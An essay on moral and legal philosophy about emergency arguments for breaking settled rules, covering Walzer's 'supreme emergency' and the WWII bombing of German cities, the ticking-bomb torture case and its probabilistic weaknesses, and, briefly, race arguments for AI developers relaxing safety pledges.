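# Emergency arguments for breaking settled rules: supreme emergency, the ticking bomb and the AI race

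## What emergency arguments claim, and against which rules

Someone who makes an emergency argument grants that a rule is sound but claims that people should break it anyway, because nothing else will avert a grave threat. Such arguments have a long history in the ethics of war and criminal law. They now also appear in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), where a company or government may cite a dangerous rival as a reason to relax its own precautions.

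Late in 1940, with France defeated and Hitler's armies advancing, Britain ordered its bomber crews to aim at the centres of German cities instead of particular military targets. The policy eventually killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) argued that the original decision was defensible because a Nazi victory would have been so terrible, and seemed so close, that British leaders could override the rights of innocent people to prevent it. He argued that the continued bombing after the summer of 1942 was not defensible.

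The ticking-bomb case is a thought experiment in which the police hold a captive who knows the location of a bomb in a crowded city. The bomb will go off within hours, the captive will not talk, and only torture will get the information in time. Many people's first reaction is that the police should torture him.

In the AI version, a company has promised not to release a powerful model until certain safeguards are in place. A competitor or a hostile state is close to building something equally capable and has made no such promise. The company's leaders argue that waiting would give the lead to someone more reckless, so they should go ahead with fewer safeguards. This is a race argument, a claim that we should build a dangerous technology, or build it less carefully, because a worse actor will build it otherwise. Race arguments are older than AI. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe,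 pressed President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first.

### The common form

Without their details, the three arguments run like this:

1. The rule is sound.
2. The threat is grave.
3. The threat is near and likely.
4. Breaking the rule would avert the threat.
5. Nothing permissible would avert it.
6. So the people facing the threat may break the rule.

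Premise 1 separates emergency arguments from a different kind of argument that often appears alongside them. In 1939 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Part of his case was that Britain, fighting for a just cause, had more rights in war than Germany did. Walzer calls this the "sliding scale" and rejects it, because the Norwegians who would suffer had done nothing to lose their own rights. He finds a second argument in Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency", which is that the Norwegians keep all their rights but Britain may have to override them anyway. Only the second is an emergency argument. Someone who says that German civilians deserved what they got, or that a company's safeguards never did any good, is denying that the rule protects anyone in the case at hand, and so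 doesn't need an emergency to justify breaking it.

The other premises can be tested separately. Testing premise 2 requires deciding how much worse the threat must be than an ordinary defeat or crime. Premise 3 depends on how soon the harm will come and how good the evidence for it is. Premise 4 depends on whether breaking the rule works, which people in a crisis tend to assume. Premise 5, the condition of last resort, fails if a lawful or harmless alternative would work.

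The argument works only if all of these premises are true. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each of premises 2 to 5, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent confident that all four are true. In practice they are seldom independent, because one intelligence report may be the evidence for several of them, and an error in it would undermine them all. A bad enough threat might warrant action even at 41 per cent, but people usually state the conclusion with much more confidence than that.

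The step to line 6 raises two further questions. The first is how the exception affects the rule afterwards, since breaking a rule once, even for good reasons, may change it. The second is who decides whether the premises are true, because the person who wants to break the rule is often the one claiming there is an emergency.

The argument also has a logical gap, because line 6 does not follow from lines 1 to 5 without a further principle. That principle is that a sound rule gives way when breaking it is the only way to avert a sufficiently grave, near and likely threat. Defenders of these arguments tend to leave it unstated, but a person can accept every factual claim about the bomb and still reject it.

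### What makes a norm settled

A settled norm is a moral or legal rule that people widely accept and normally follow without debating it each time. A norm can be settled and still be broken, as states have bombed civilians and tortured prisoners throughout the period in which rules against both were in force. A better sign that a norm is settled is that people hide or deny violations, or feel that they owe an explanation for them.

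Civilian immunity, the rule that no one may deliberately attack civilians in war, passes this test even in the case that damaged it most. In June 1940 a British directive still forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the policy changed, some British officers kept objecting on principle to attacks on civilians. As late as 1944, according to opinion surveys that Walzer cites, the overwhelming majority of the British public believed that the raids were hitting only military targets, despite plenty of evidence to the contrary. Walzer guesses that they wanted to believe it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had given up the rule.

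The rule is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Parties to any armed conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct attacks only against combatants. Philosophers disagree only narrowly about the rule. Igor Primoratz observes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that any plausible ethics of war will include protection for civilians. Some just war theorists hold that this protection is absolute, while others, including Walzer, would allow exceptions only in the most extreme circumstances.

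The ban on torture has a longer written history. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria published the classic attack on judicial torture in 1764, and several European monarchies had abolished the practice by the end of the following decade. The modern treaty is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture*, adopted by the General Assembly in 1984 and in force since 1987. Its Article 2(2) is the most important legal text on emergency arguments about torture. Under it, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture. The article lists war, the threat of war and domestic political turmoil, which are the circumstances a government would be most likely to plead, and then adds "any other public emergency" to cover the rest.

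So the drafters foresaw the emergency argument and rejected it in advance. That means lawyers cannot defend an exception for the ticking-bomb case by saying, as they often do about other rules, that the drafters never imagined such a situation. Anyone who argues that a public emergency justifies torture is arguing that the treaty is wrong, and should say so.

A company's voluntary AI safety pledge is much weaker. It usually takes the form of a safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards a developer will have in place before it trains or releases more capable models. The first frameworks were published in 2023. No treaty backs these pledges, the company can normally rewrite its own, and there has been little time for following them to become a habit, so it is doubtful that such a pledge is a settled norm.

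If a grave enough threat can justify setting aside even civilian immunity, then a lesser one can surely justify setting aside a three-year-old corporate policy, and a developer need not show that it faces anything like Nazi Germany before it revises the document. But the developer also has an older, well-accepted duty not to expose other people to serious danger without their consent, and it cannot amend that duty by publishing a new version of its policy. When a developer invokes an emergency, it therefore matters whether it proposes to break the policy or the duty.

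### Where the ticking bomb comes from

The ticking-bomb case has two sources, and the later one probably does not derive from the older. The older is a set of manuscripts by Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, the doctrine that right acts are those that produce the most happiness. In the late 1770s Bentham wrote two short pieces defending torture in some criminal investigations. His stock example is weak by modern standards. Two men set fire to a house and one escapes, and Bentham would put the other on the rack until he names his accomplice. Bentham does not suppose that anyone's life is in danger or that the escaped man will certainly strike again, and he does not address the possibility that the prisoner will give a false name. He also wanted to spare people accused of treason or sedition from torture, because he thought they might be the public's best friends.

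By 1804 Bentham's position had changed. In a fragment called "Means of extraction for extraordinary occasions", he imagined a criminal who knows where a hundred innocent people are being tortured, or are about to be, and refuses to tell. There is no time for ordinary legal procedure, and the sole purpose of torturing him is to rescue the hundred. This example has most of the elements of the modern case except the bomb. Bentham had the aftermath of the Irish Rebellion of 1798 in mind, so the man being tortured was now something close to an enemy of the state, a category of people Bentham had earlier wanted to protect.

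None of this reached the public in Bentham's lifetime. The torture manuscripts became public only in 1973, and the 1804 fragment became well known later, when the American lawyer Alan Dershowitz used it to argue for judicial "torture warrants".

Scholars credit Jean Lartéguy's novel *Les Centurions* with the first use of the ticking bomb as a plot device, according to David Fitzgerald's *Sexual Violence, Counterinsurgents, and the Legacies of Jean Lartéguy's The Centurions* (2020). Lartéguy, a French war reporter, published the novel in 1960, during Algeria's war of independence from France. He sides firmly with his main characters, French paratroopers who break the resistance in Algiers by torturing prisoners. The book sold 450,000 copies in France and later acquired a cult following in the United States military. General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan,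 kept a copy with him in both wars, though he made clear that he did not approve of the paratroopers' interrogations. An early draft of the US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies used Lartéguy's scenario to illustrate an ethical dilemma. Fitzgerald quotes the colonel responsible for the ethics chapter as protesting that "we have to get over *The Centurions*", and the final version contained a short criticism of French methods.

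In the novel, the captive gives way quickly and the paratroopers learn where the bombs are. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are true in the story because Lartéguy made them true, and a philosopher who sets up the case for a seminar stipulates them. This is an acceptable way to isolate a moral question, but it gives no evidence about how often a real interrogator is in that position.

### What the main ethical positions imply

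If all five premises are true, whether the interrogator may torture depends on the unstated principle, which moral philosophers disagree about.

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. If torturing one person leads to a better outcome than letting the bomb go off, a consequentialist will say that torture is right, and on the simplest version of the view the interrogator is obliged to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Torture* notes that defenders of torture in emergencies often hold some view of this kind, and it treats Bentham's 1804 argument as the classic statement. The same reasoning favours torturing an innocent person, such as the bomber's young daughter, if that would produce the information faster. It does not require an emergency either, since a small net gain would be enough. A consequentialist can still oppose torture by counting its wider effects, such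 as the training of torturers and the abuse of later prisoners. Some assess rules instead of single acts, and they may support a flat ban because they think a ban with exceptions does more harm.

Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences of refraining. An absolutist about torture can grant premises 1 to 5 and still deny line 6. Kant endorsed the old saying "do justice though the world perish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the objection to this view with a hidden nuclear device: unless someone tortures an innocent person, ten others will die, or a thousand, or a million. Many people think that a morality which forbids torture even to prevent a million deaths must be mistaken. The absolutist answers that a right act can have a tragic result. This view is easily confused with the claim that torture never works,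 because many opponents of torture assert both. But someone who objects only because torture fails is disputing premise 4, and should drop the objection if the evidence shows otherwise.

Threshold deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, unless the harm of refraining passes a very high threshold. In the encyclopedia's example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies in between. In some versions the threshold is fixed, while in others it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so it might be lower for torturing a captive who planted the bomb than for torturing a bystander.

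Emergency arguments fit most naturally with threshold deontology, which gives weight to both the rule and the exception. But it is hard to justify any particular threshold, such as a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out that if the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it seems one could drag another person into danger and then permissibly kill an innocent person to save them all, including the newcomer. Nobody has a fully convincing answer to these problems. In practice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, threshold deontologists usually set the threshold so high that their verdicts resemble those of absolutists. They would allow torture in the imaginary ticking-bomb case, for example, but forbid it in nearly every real police case.

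Letting the interrogator off can mean either justifying the torture or excusing it. A justified act is permissible, so another interrogator in the same position may do the same. An excused act is still wrong, but we do not fully blame the person who did it, perhaps because he acted in terror or under unbearable pressure, and his colleagues cannot treat his case as permission. An absolutist can therefore condemn the torture and still feel some mercy towards the torturer. Article 2(2) rules out a justification, but how severely a court should punish someone who tortured in real desperation is a separate question.

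Walzer's view of the bombing does not fit neatly under either heading. He thinks British leaders had to bomb the cities while the danger lasted, which sounds like a justification. But he also says that in doing so they accepted "the burdens of criminality", because the people they killed had kept all their rights. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, where a leader can do what is right on balance and still be guilty of a wrong.

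## How grave the threat must be: Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill, but he thought Churchill had used it months too soon. Walzer uses the plan to mine Norwegian waters to show what must be true before anyone can claim such an emergency.

The iron ore that Churchill wanted to cut off came from northern Sweden. When the Baltic froze in winter, trains carried it to the Norwegian port of Narvik, and German ships took it down the coast inside Norwegian territorial waters, where the British navy could not lawfully stop them. In September 1939 Churchill first proposed laying mines to force the ships out to sea, but the Foreign Office objected that Norway was neutral. He also backed a bigger scheme to send troops across Norway and Sweden to help Finland, which the Soviet Union had attacked. Under the General Staff's plan, only one battalion would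 have reached Finland, while three divisions would have stayed along the route and seized the ore at its source. The Cabinet shelved the scheme when the Finns sued for peace in March 1940, and Churchill returned to his proposal to lay mines.

Churchill told the Cabinet that defeat would mean "an age of barbaric violence", and that "small nations must not tie our hands". Walzer agrees about what defeat would have meant. But he divides any plea of necessity into two claims, that winning is morally necessary and that breaking the rule is necessary to win. He compares Churchill with Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor who told parliament in August 1914 that German troops had entered neutral Belgium. The chancellor admitted that this broke international law and wronged the Belgians, but pleaded that "necessity knows no law". Walzer thinks this was the right kind of argument, but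 that the facts didn't support it. Germany's survival was not at stake, and marching through Belgium was a quick way to beat France, not the only way to defend Germany.

Churchill's case fails only on the second claim. When he made it, the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British had full confidence in their navy. The British hoped for a quick success, so the mining was "overriding at the first minute rather than the last". Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had known of the British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day. Germany occupied Norway for the rest of the war and kept its supply of ore.

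### The two criteria

For Walzer, a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He insists on both because people at war seldom agree about how serious a danger is, and so they tend to judge it by its closeness alone. He quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who predicted in 1932 that no treaty would prevent the bombing of cities, because a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that we often expect people to accept the risk of death rather than kill a bystander. He adds that leaders say their backs are to the wall before every sort of defeat. A losing country may give up some territory, pay reparations, lose its independence or see millions of its people murdered, and most of these outcomes are nowhere near bad enough to count as a supreme emergency.

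Walzer treats Nazism as a threat grave enough for a supreme emergency. He calls it "evil objectified in the world" and says that the consequences of its final victory would have been beyond calculation. He assumes this, pointing to the record of Nazi rule instead of arguing for it. Few readers will object, but he therefore gives an example of a sufficient danger and only a rough definition. Anyone with a different threat in mind has to judge how closely it resembles Nazism, and much of the later criticism is about how to do that.

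The existence of an evil regime is not enough to meet the standard. In a 2006 preface, Walzer rejected the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, partly because Saddam Hussein's government was not then engaged in aggression or mass murder. He wrote that leaders should respond to the evil a regime is doing, not to evil it has done or might do. He was discussing the decision to go to war, which should require less justification than killing civilians on purpose.

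### The bombing of Germany, and Hiroshima

For Walzer, Britain's supreme emergency began with the fall of France in the summer of 1940 and lasted two years. During that time, Bomber Command was Britain's only means of attacking Germany itself. Its crews could operate effectively only at night, when they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city, so bombing Germany meant bombing cities. A 1941 study found that, of the aircraft that had succeeded in attacking their targets, only a third had dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point.

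Walzer asks the reader to imagine being a leader who must decide whether to order the raids, when the chance of eventually defeating Germany would fall sharply without them. He gives no figure because he does not know what the odds were or how to calculate them. The leader has to "wager" a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil. Walzer says the leader must order the raids if he has studied the case, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives, and if his fear is not hysterical or self-serving. Even if Britain wins, the leader may have been wrong, because it might have won without the raids.

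Walzer uses Churchill's words to show when the emergency ended. In July 1942 Churchill wrote that bombing had been Britain's answer when it was fighting alone, but that Soviet resistance and American help had since opened other possibilities. He still wanted to continue the bombing. By then the Soviet Union had been in the war for thirteen months and the United States for seven, so a reader could accept Walzer's reasoning and still date the end of the emergency earlier than he does.

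Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after that summer. Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from early 1942, defended the later raids by arguing that they would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer doubts that they did, but thinks the defence would fail even if they had. In his view, a slower Allied victory, unlike a Nazi victory, was not a grave enough threat to override the rights of civilians.

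He also warns against thinking that German civilians were less innocent than others. The Allies killed many French people when they bombed military targets in occupied France, but they did not aim at French residential districts. Walzer asks how we would feel about a policy of deliberately killing French civilians to defeat Hitler. Most of us would find it harder to accept than the bombing of German civilians, even though a child in Hamburg had done no more to lose her rights than a child in Paris.

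In 1945, American leaders made a similar argument about saving lives. Their military advisers thought the war with Japan might last until late 1946 and cost as many as a million more American casualties, with far heavier Japanese losses. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, believed no one in his position could have refused to use a weapon that might prevent this. Walzer answers that Stimson was mostly counting deaths that the United States itself was threatening to cause. Britain in 1940 could say that if it did not bomb cities, the Nazis would conquer Europe. The American argument was that if the United States did not drop the atomic bomb, it would keep firebombing Japanese cities and then invade. It faced that choice only because it was demanding unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks it should have tried to negotiate first.

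One weak point in Walzer's case is his claim that Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than the Nazis. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whose criticism Primoratz reports, objects that Japanese atrocities were also systematic and on a huge scale. Japanese troops were also still occupying much of China in August 1945, so not all the expected deaths depended on American decisions. But Walzer's verdict does not depend on the comparison with the Nazis, because Japan had already lost the war and no Japanese victory was imminent, however terrible one would have been.

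The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted the exception in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) and used it to condemn the atomic attacks, as Bellamy notes in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004). Rawls describes Nazism partly as a threat to constitutional democracy and its place in European history, whereas Walzer's exception can protect any political community. Rawls is also stricter about evidence. He thinks Britain could justifiably have bombed German cities only if it was sure of doing some substantial good, which rules out at least some of the wagers Walzer would allow.

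### Why the survival of a community, and not a count of lives

We do not normally let a person kill a bystander to save his own life, so Walzer has to explain why a nation may do something that none of its citizens could. He rejects the answer that it is "only a matter of arithmetic", with fewer people dying so that more can live, because large nations would then have more extensive rights than small ones. If only numbers mattered, Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, could not justify killing half a million enemy civilians to survive, while China could justify killing hundreds of millions.

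Walzer's own answer is that the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest values of international society. We can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, he says, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be "literally unbearable". He admits some "hesitation and worry" about extending the exception to a danger facing only one nation. He also doubts he can explain a community's larger rights without giving it a kind of transcendence he doesn't believe in.

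Walzer's later essay "Emergency Ethics" gives a fuller explanation. He borrows Edmund Burke's picture of a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Such a community can survive the loss of territory, prestige or a particular government, but if it loses what Walzer calls its "ongoingness", a way of life ends along with the individual lives. A death toll doesn't measure that loss, so Walzer can treat a threat to a small people as seriously as a threat to a large one.

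Numbers still matter. Walzer says that even after the emergency has lifted the rule, leaders must act usefully and in proportion. They therefore have to weigh a number of enemy dead against the continued existence of a community, though he has just argued that a community's existence cannot be expressed as a number of deaths. He does not explain how to make that comparison.

Walzer also thinks a leader's position matters. Leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law, he writes, but "they cannot sacrifice their countrymen". An absolutist will reply that a prime minister who refuses to burn Hamburg has not sacrificed the people of London, because if the Germans then kill them, the Germans are responsible. Walzer would have to answer that the prime minister's job is to protect Londoners, and that he doesn't fulfil it by pointing out who is to blame.

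Bellamy thinks the whole exception contradicts the rest of Walzer's book. Walzer bases civilian immunity on rights and criticises utilitarians for trading those rights away, yet he calls his own position "the utilitarianism of extremity". Bellamy concludes that Walzer makes the rights of civilians conditional. He does, but this is not a contradiction because, as Primoratz points out, someone can reject the utilitarian claim that only consequences matter and still think that consequences sometimes matter enough to outweigh a right. This view is threshold deontology, and Walzer sets the threshold at the destruction of a people. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, also defends Walzer's consistency, arguing that he never claimed to derive morality from a single principle.

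### Why the leader is still guilty

Walzer's leader has dirty hands because the victims' rights "are still standing at the very moment they are overridden". Walzer had developed this idea four years earlier in *Political Action* (1973), an essay about politicians who can prevent something very bad only by breaking an important moral rule. He argues there that we should not want to be governed by people whose first concern is keeping their hands clean.

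One of Walzer's examples from 1973 is a leader who has to decide whether to torture a suspected terrorist in the hope of preventing an attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that this is much less extreme than the near-catastrophe he required in 1977. So a writer who cites Walzer to defend torture in an ordinary terrorism case is relying on his 1973 standard, and would have trouble meeting the later one.

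In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer keeps both the high standard and the guilt. He writes that "there are no moments in human history that are not governed by moral rules", as quoted in *Walzer and War*, Calder's review of the book that contains the essay. He also says that an extreme danger makes "great immoralities morally possible".

In *Just and Unjust Wars* Walzer looks at what this guilt should mean in public life. After the war Britain denied Harris the peerage that other well-known commanders received, and put up no plaque to the bomber crews, although they had suffered very heavy losses. Harris felt that the government had made him a scapegoat, and Walzer thinks the complaint was fair, since Churchill deserved a full share of the blame. He says Churchill would have done better to tell the country what wrongs had been done to secure its survival, and to praise the crews' courage while insisting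 that no one could take pride in what they had done. Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong. Walzer accepts the snub to Harris as a small and rather cruel way of reaffirming the rule.

Some critics think the guilt adds nothing except paradox. Primoratz sees a supreme emergency as a conflict between two duties, one weightier than the other. The leader should act on the weightier duty and feel regret about the other, as people do in less dramatic conflicts. Primoratz and Walzer would give the leader the same advice, but they disagree about whether a leader who has followed it deserves blame. That disagreement doesn't affect the decision, though it matters a good deal to the survivors and to the leader's reputation.

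Brian Orend, who has written a book on Walzer's ethics of war, gives a different answer. He says that killing the civilians is simply wrong, and so is letting one's own people be massacred. In his view, a country that kills civilians under such extreme pressure may be excused, but it has no right to kill them. He compares the country to a man who, attacked by a murderer, grabs a bystander to use as a shield. We might forgive the man if he acted from blind terror.

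Primoratz replies that governments do not decide to bomb cities in blind terror. Committees discuss the plan with time to think, and they would exclude any minister who was too frightened to reason. That seems right about Britain in 1940. Orend's view also doesn't help ministers decide what they ought to do, because they cannot settle that question by predicting that they will later have an excuse.

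Finally, Colaner objects to the paradox in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*. He argues that Walzer and Orend both help people who say that "war is hell" and has no rules, since both admit that the rules give way when survival is at stake. But the American general William Sherman, who made the saying famous, used it to put all the blame on the side that had started the war. Walzer leaves blame on the side fighting justly, and thinks its leaders can rightly break the rule in only a handful of cases.

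### Who can claim the exception, and for what loss

C.A.J. Coady, another philosopher Primoratz discusses, asks why only states should be able to claim a supreme emergency. Walzer had argued that terrorism by non-state groups is never justified. Yet some insurgents can reasonably claim to be defending a stateless people, who may face something as bad as a conquered nation would. Coady also asks why the exception should not cover a huge corporation that very many people depend on for their living, or even an individual in a desperate position. Each extension makes the exception less rare, and it was tolerable because it was rare. Coady would rather have no exception for anyone.

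When Walzer reprinted his essay on terrorism in 2004, he conceded that terrorism by a non-state group might be justified in a supreme emergency, but only if the group faced genocide. He said that none of the recent terrorist campaigns met this condition. His concession allows for stateless peoples but sets them a stricter test than he had set for Britain.

Coady's example of a corporation is easier to answer. When a large company fails, its employees may suffer badly, but they still have their country, language, families and legal protection, so they have not lost the kind of community Walzer describes. The case of individuals is harder, because death is as final for one person as for a million. Primoratz replies that scale makes a moral difference, and that a people provides the setting for every part of its members' lives.

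Nathanson objects that Walzer uses two standards. In writing about the Nazis, Walzer describes a threat to "everything decent in our lives", but elsewhere he describes the enslavement or extermination of a nation. The first standard is too loose, because frightened people can sincerely apply it to almost anything. Nathanson thinks that many Americans would have called the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, and that supporters of Osama bin Laden probably saw Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their own lives. The second standard is clearer, but Nathanson doubts that it fits Britain in 1940, the case it was supposed to explain.

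Primoratz tries to repair the theory by narrowing it. He finds four different thresholds in Walzer's writings:

- a threat to morality itself
- the extermination or enslavement of many peoples
- the extermination or enslavement of one people
- a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community

He rejects the first as unintelligible, since prisoners and even guards in Nazi and Soviet camps went on making moral judgements. The last could mean either that a people will be wiped out or only that a state will lose its independence. Losing independence sometimes matters little, and preventing it never justifies a massacre.

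He also drops enslavement, arguing that people can hope to be freed from it. This leaves two kinds of "moral disaster": the extermination of a people and its violent expulsion from its land. Because he speaks of peoples rather than states, a stateless people can claim the exception too. He requires very strong reasons for believing that attacks on civilians will work and that nothing else will, and he rejects Walzer's wager with innocent lives.

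This is clearer than Walzer's version, and a cautious reader should probably prefer it. Its boundary is still odd, because Primoratz excludes enslavement as reversible but includes expulsion, even though exiled peoples have sometimes returned to their land. His list of disasters also does not by itself establish his view that the British bombing was an "utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity". A Nazi victory threatened several peoples with extermination, even if the British were not among them, and he agrees that a threat to several peoples is a stronger reason than a threat to one. His strict standard of evidence does more to rule out the raids. In late 1940, when Britain began bombing city centres, the Nazis had not yet started the systematic murder of Europe's Jews, and no one had strong grounds for thinking that the raids would prevent it.

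Walzer's chapter on nuclear deterrence shows how far his threshold can move. He thinks it immoral to threaten to kill millions of people in another country's cities, but finds the threat defensible because with nuclear weapons "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". His argument requires only that surrender would mean losing values central to a nation's independence, even if Soviet rule would not have been a great evil. That sounds more like the ordinary defeats he had earlier said were not enough to justify breaking the rules. In his defence, the danger also included the nuclear destruction of whole peoples, which would pass any test, and he was justifying only the threat. He describes using the weapons in retaliation as "pure destructiveness".

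### Whether both sides can claim it

Each side in a war tends to believe it is the one in danger. Bellamy gives the example of the Serbs in the 1990s, who had reason, from their own point of view, to fear that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion. Their leaders could have used Walzer's argument to defend attacks on Bosnian and Kosovar civilians. Bellamy does not find that defence very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's theory makes it possible to offer.

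Walzer holds that the rules of war bind soldiers equally, whichever side is in the right. If the supreme emergency exception is one of those rules, an aggressor should be able to invoke it too. In early 1945 Germany was losing a war it had started, and about twelve million ethnic Germans would flee or be driven from their homes in eastern Europe. That looks like a moral disaster in Primoratz's sense, yet hardly anyone would say that it entitled the Nazi leadership to massacre Soviet civilians.

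Walzer's defenders can limit the exception to the side with a just cause, which excludes Nazi Germany. Walzer writes of "a nation fighting a just war" when he explains what leaders may have to do, and Lund states the exception in the same way. But the exception then applies to only one side, while the rest of the rules of war are supposed to apply equally to both. Anyone who invokes it must also first show that their cause is just, which in practice both sides will claim.

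Walzer has replied to a more general version of this complaint. In *Michael Walzer Responds*, written for the magazine *Dissent*, he notes that Saddam Hussein's propagandists appealed to civilian immunity during the Gulf War. Bad people can misuse any moral language, he says, and "that's an argument for critical use, not for no use". This is a good answer about moral language in general, but it is less reassuring about a permission to kill civilians. A government that misuses that permission may destroy a city, which is far worse than the debating point it would usually gain by misusing the rule of immunity.

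Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether our enemies could use the idea too, and suggests a different reading of Walzer. On this reading, Walzer was reflecting on what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes rise so high that the conditions that normally make restraint workable have broken down. He was not proposing an amendment to the laws of war. This removes part of the problem, since enemies cannot invoke an exception that the law does not contain. But it gives a leader less help in deciding whether to break the rules than a reading on which Walzer offers two criteria.

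### Whether every just war is a supreme emergency

Even a war fought within the rules kills civilians. Armies bomb factories and bridges knowing that people nearby will die, and just war theorists usually permit this under the doctrine of double effect. According to this doctrine, an act that foreseeably causes harm may be permissible if the harm is neither the aim nor a means to it, and the good achieved is great enough. Walzer adds that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians.

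Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that Walzer defines supreme emergency too narrowly. In Neu's view, leaders face a supreme emergency whenever they have moral reasons to do something that they know will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. It follows that any justifiable war would be a supreme emergency. Neu does not say whether any war can be justified.

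Bellamy's alternative to Walzer's exception shows why this objection has some force. He would never allow an army to target civilians. But in a supreme emergency he would let pilots fly higher and drop more bombs to make up for the lost accuracy, and let soldiers treat people of uncertain status as combatants. He would even permit the use of small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. He thinks fewer civilians would probably die this way than under Walzer's rule, but concedes that he cannot prove it.

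The best reply to Neu is that only some attackers need civilians to suffer in order to succeed. A crew bombing an aircraft factory can succeed even if everyone nearby has already left. When the British tried to break German morale by destroying working-class housing, they needed people to suffer, and would have failed if the streets had been empty. This difference is a reason to treat the deliberate killing of civilians as a separate wrong with its own, much higher threshold. It does not make the deaths near the factory easy to justify, and it may not matter much to the people who live there.

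## How near and certain the threat must be: the ticking bomb

Walzer required the danger to be both imminent and terrible, but he could not say how likely a Nazi victory was. Philosophers who use the ticking-bomb case avoid that problem by stipulating the facts. In the American philosopher Henry Shue's 1978 version, a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the middle of Paris, and there is no time to evacuate anyone. In Michael Levin's later version, published in *Newsweek*, an atomic bomb on Manhattan Island will go off at noon, and the police catch the terrorist at ten that morning.

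The ticking bomb case was originally less clear-cut. In Walzer's 1973 essay, the captured rebel leader "knows or probably knows" where the bombs are. McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, describes how later writers dropped the "probably", made the bomb nuclear and added that torture was the only hope. He thinks these changes made the example less realistic but more useful for moral reflection.

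It also made the example more useful in politics. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, in *The Truth about Torture*, argued that even an imaginary nuclear bomb "establishes the principle" that torture is not always impermissible. He added that smaller versions are common, because police often catch terrorists who have just set a car bomb or sent out a suicide bomber. Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, describes how easily a speaker can move from a listener's answer about this one case to a wider conclusion about torture. A single counterexample refutes a rule that allows no exceptions, so Krauthammer's principle holds if we share his judgement about the bomb. How much the principle matters depends on how many real situations resemble the example.

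### What the interrogators would have to know

Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, lists what interrogators would have to know before they were really in this position:

1. There is a bomb.
2. They have captured the right person.
3. He knows where the bomb is.
4. He will not talk without torture.
5. Torture is likely to make him talk.
6. He cannot hold out, or mislead them, until the bomb goes off.
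7. The torture will not kill him or knock him unconscious.
8. Nothing else, such as evacuating the building, would save the lives.

In the Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* (2009), the philosopher Fritz Allhoff, who defends using the example, adds the condition that the police must be able to disarm the bomb in time once they have the information.

A shorter deadline makes it easier to believe that torture is the last resort but harder to believe that it will work in time. In Levin's version the police have two hours, too little time to empty Manhattan or find another informant, but the terrorist also has to keep silent, or keep lying, for only two hours. If the bomb were set for the following week, he would find it much harder to hold out, but the police would have a week to search, trace his associates and move people away.

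Luban examined three supposed real-life examples of the ticking bomb and found them disputed at best and urban legends at worst. He suspects that people dwell on the scenario partly because they hate the captive and confuse a wish to punish him with a wish to save lives. That may be true of some people, but someone with vengeful motives could still have a good argument.

### How the probabilities combine

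Luban calls the chance that all the conditions hold "vanishingly slight", but he gives no figures. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so any numbers are invented, though they can still illustrate how the conditions combine.

Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a bomb exists, a 0.9 chance that the police have the right person if it does, a 0.9 chance that he knows where it is if both are true, and so on through all eight conditions. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If each probability is 0.8, it is about 0.17. The calculation doesn't assume that the conditions are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier conditions as true.

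Interrogators who were 90 per cent sure of each condition would therefore be more likely than not to torture someone without saving anyone who could not have been saved otherwise. In 19 per cent of such cases, either there would be no bomb or they would have the wrong person. To be 90 per cent sure that all eight conditions held, they would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each. Adding Allhoff's condition about disarming the bomb, also at 0.9, lowers the probability that every condition holds from 0.43 to 0.39.

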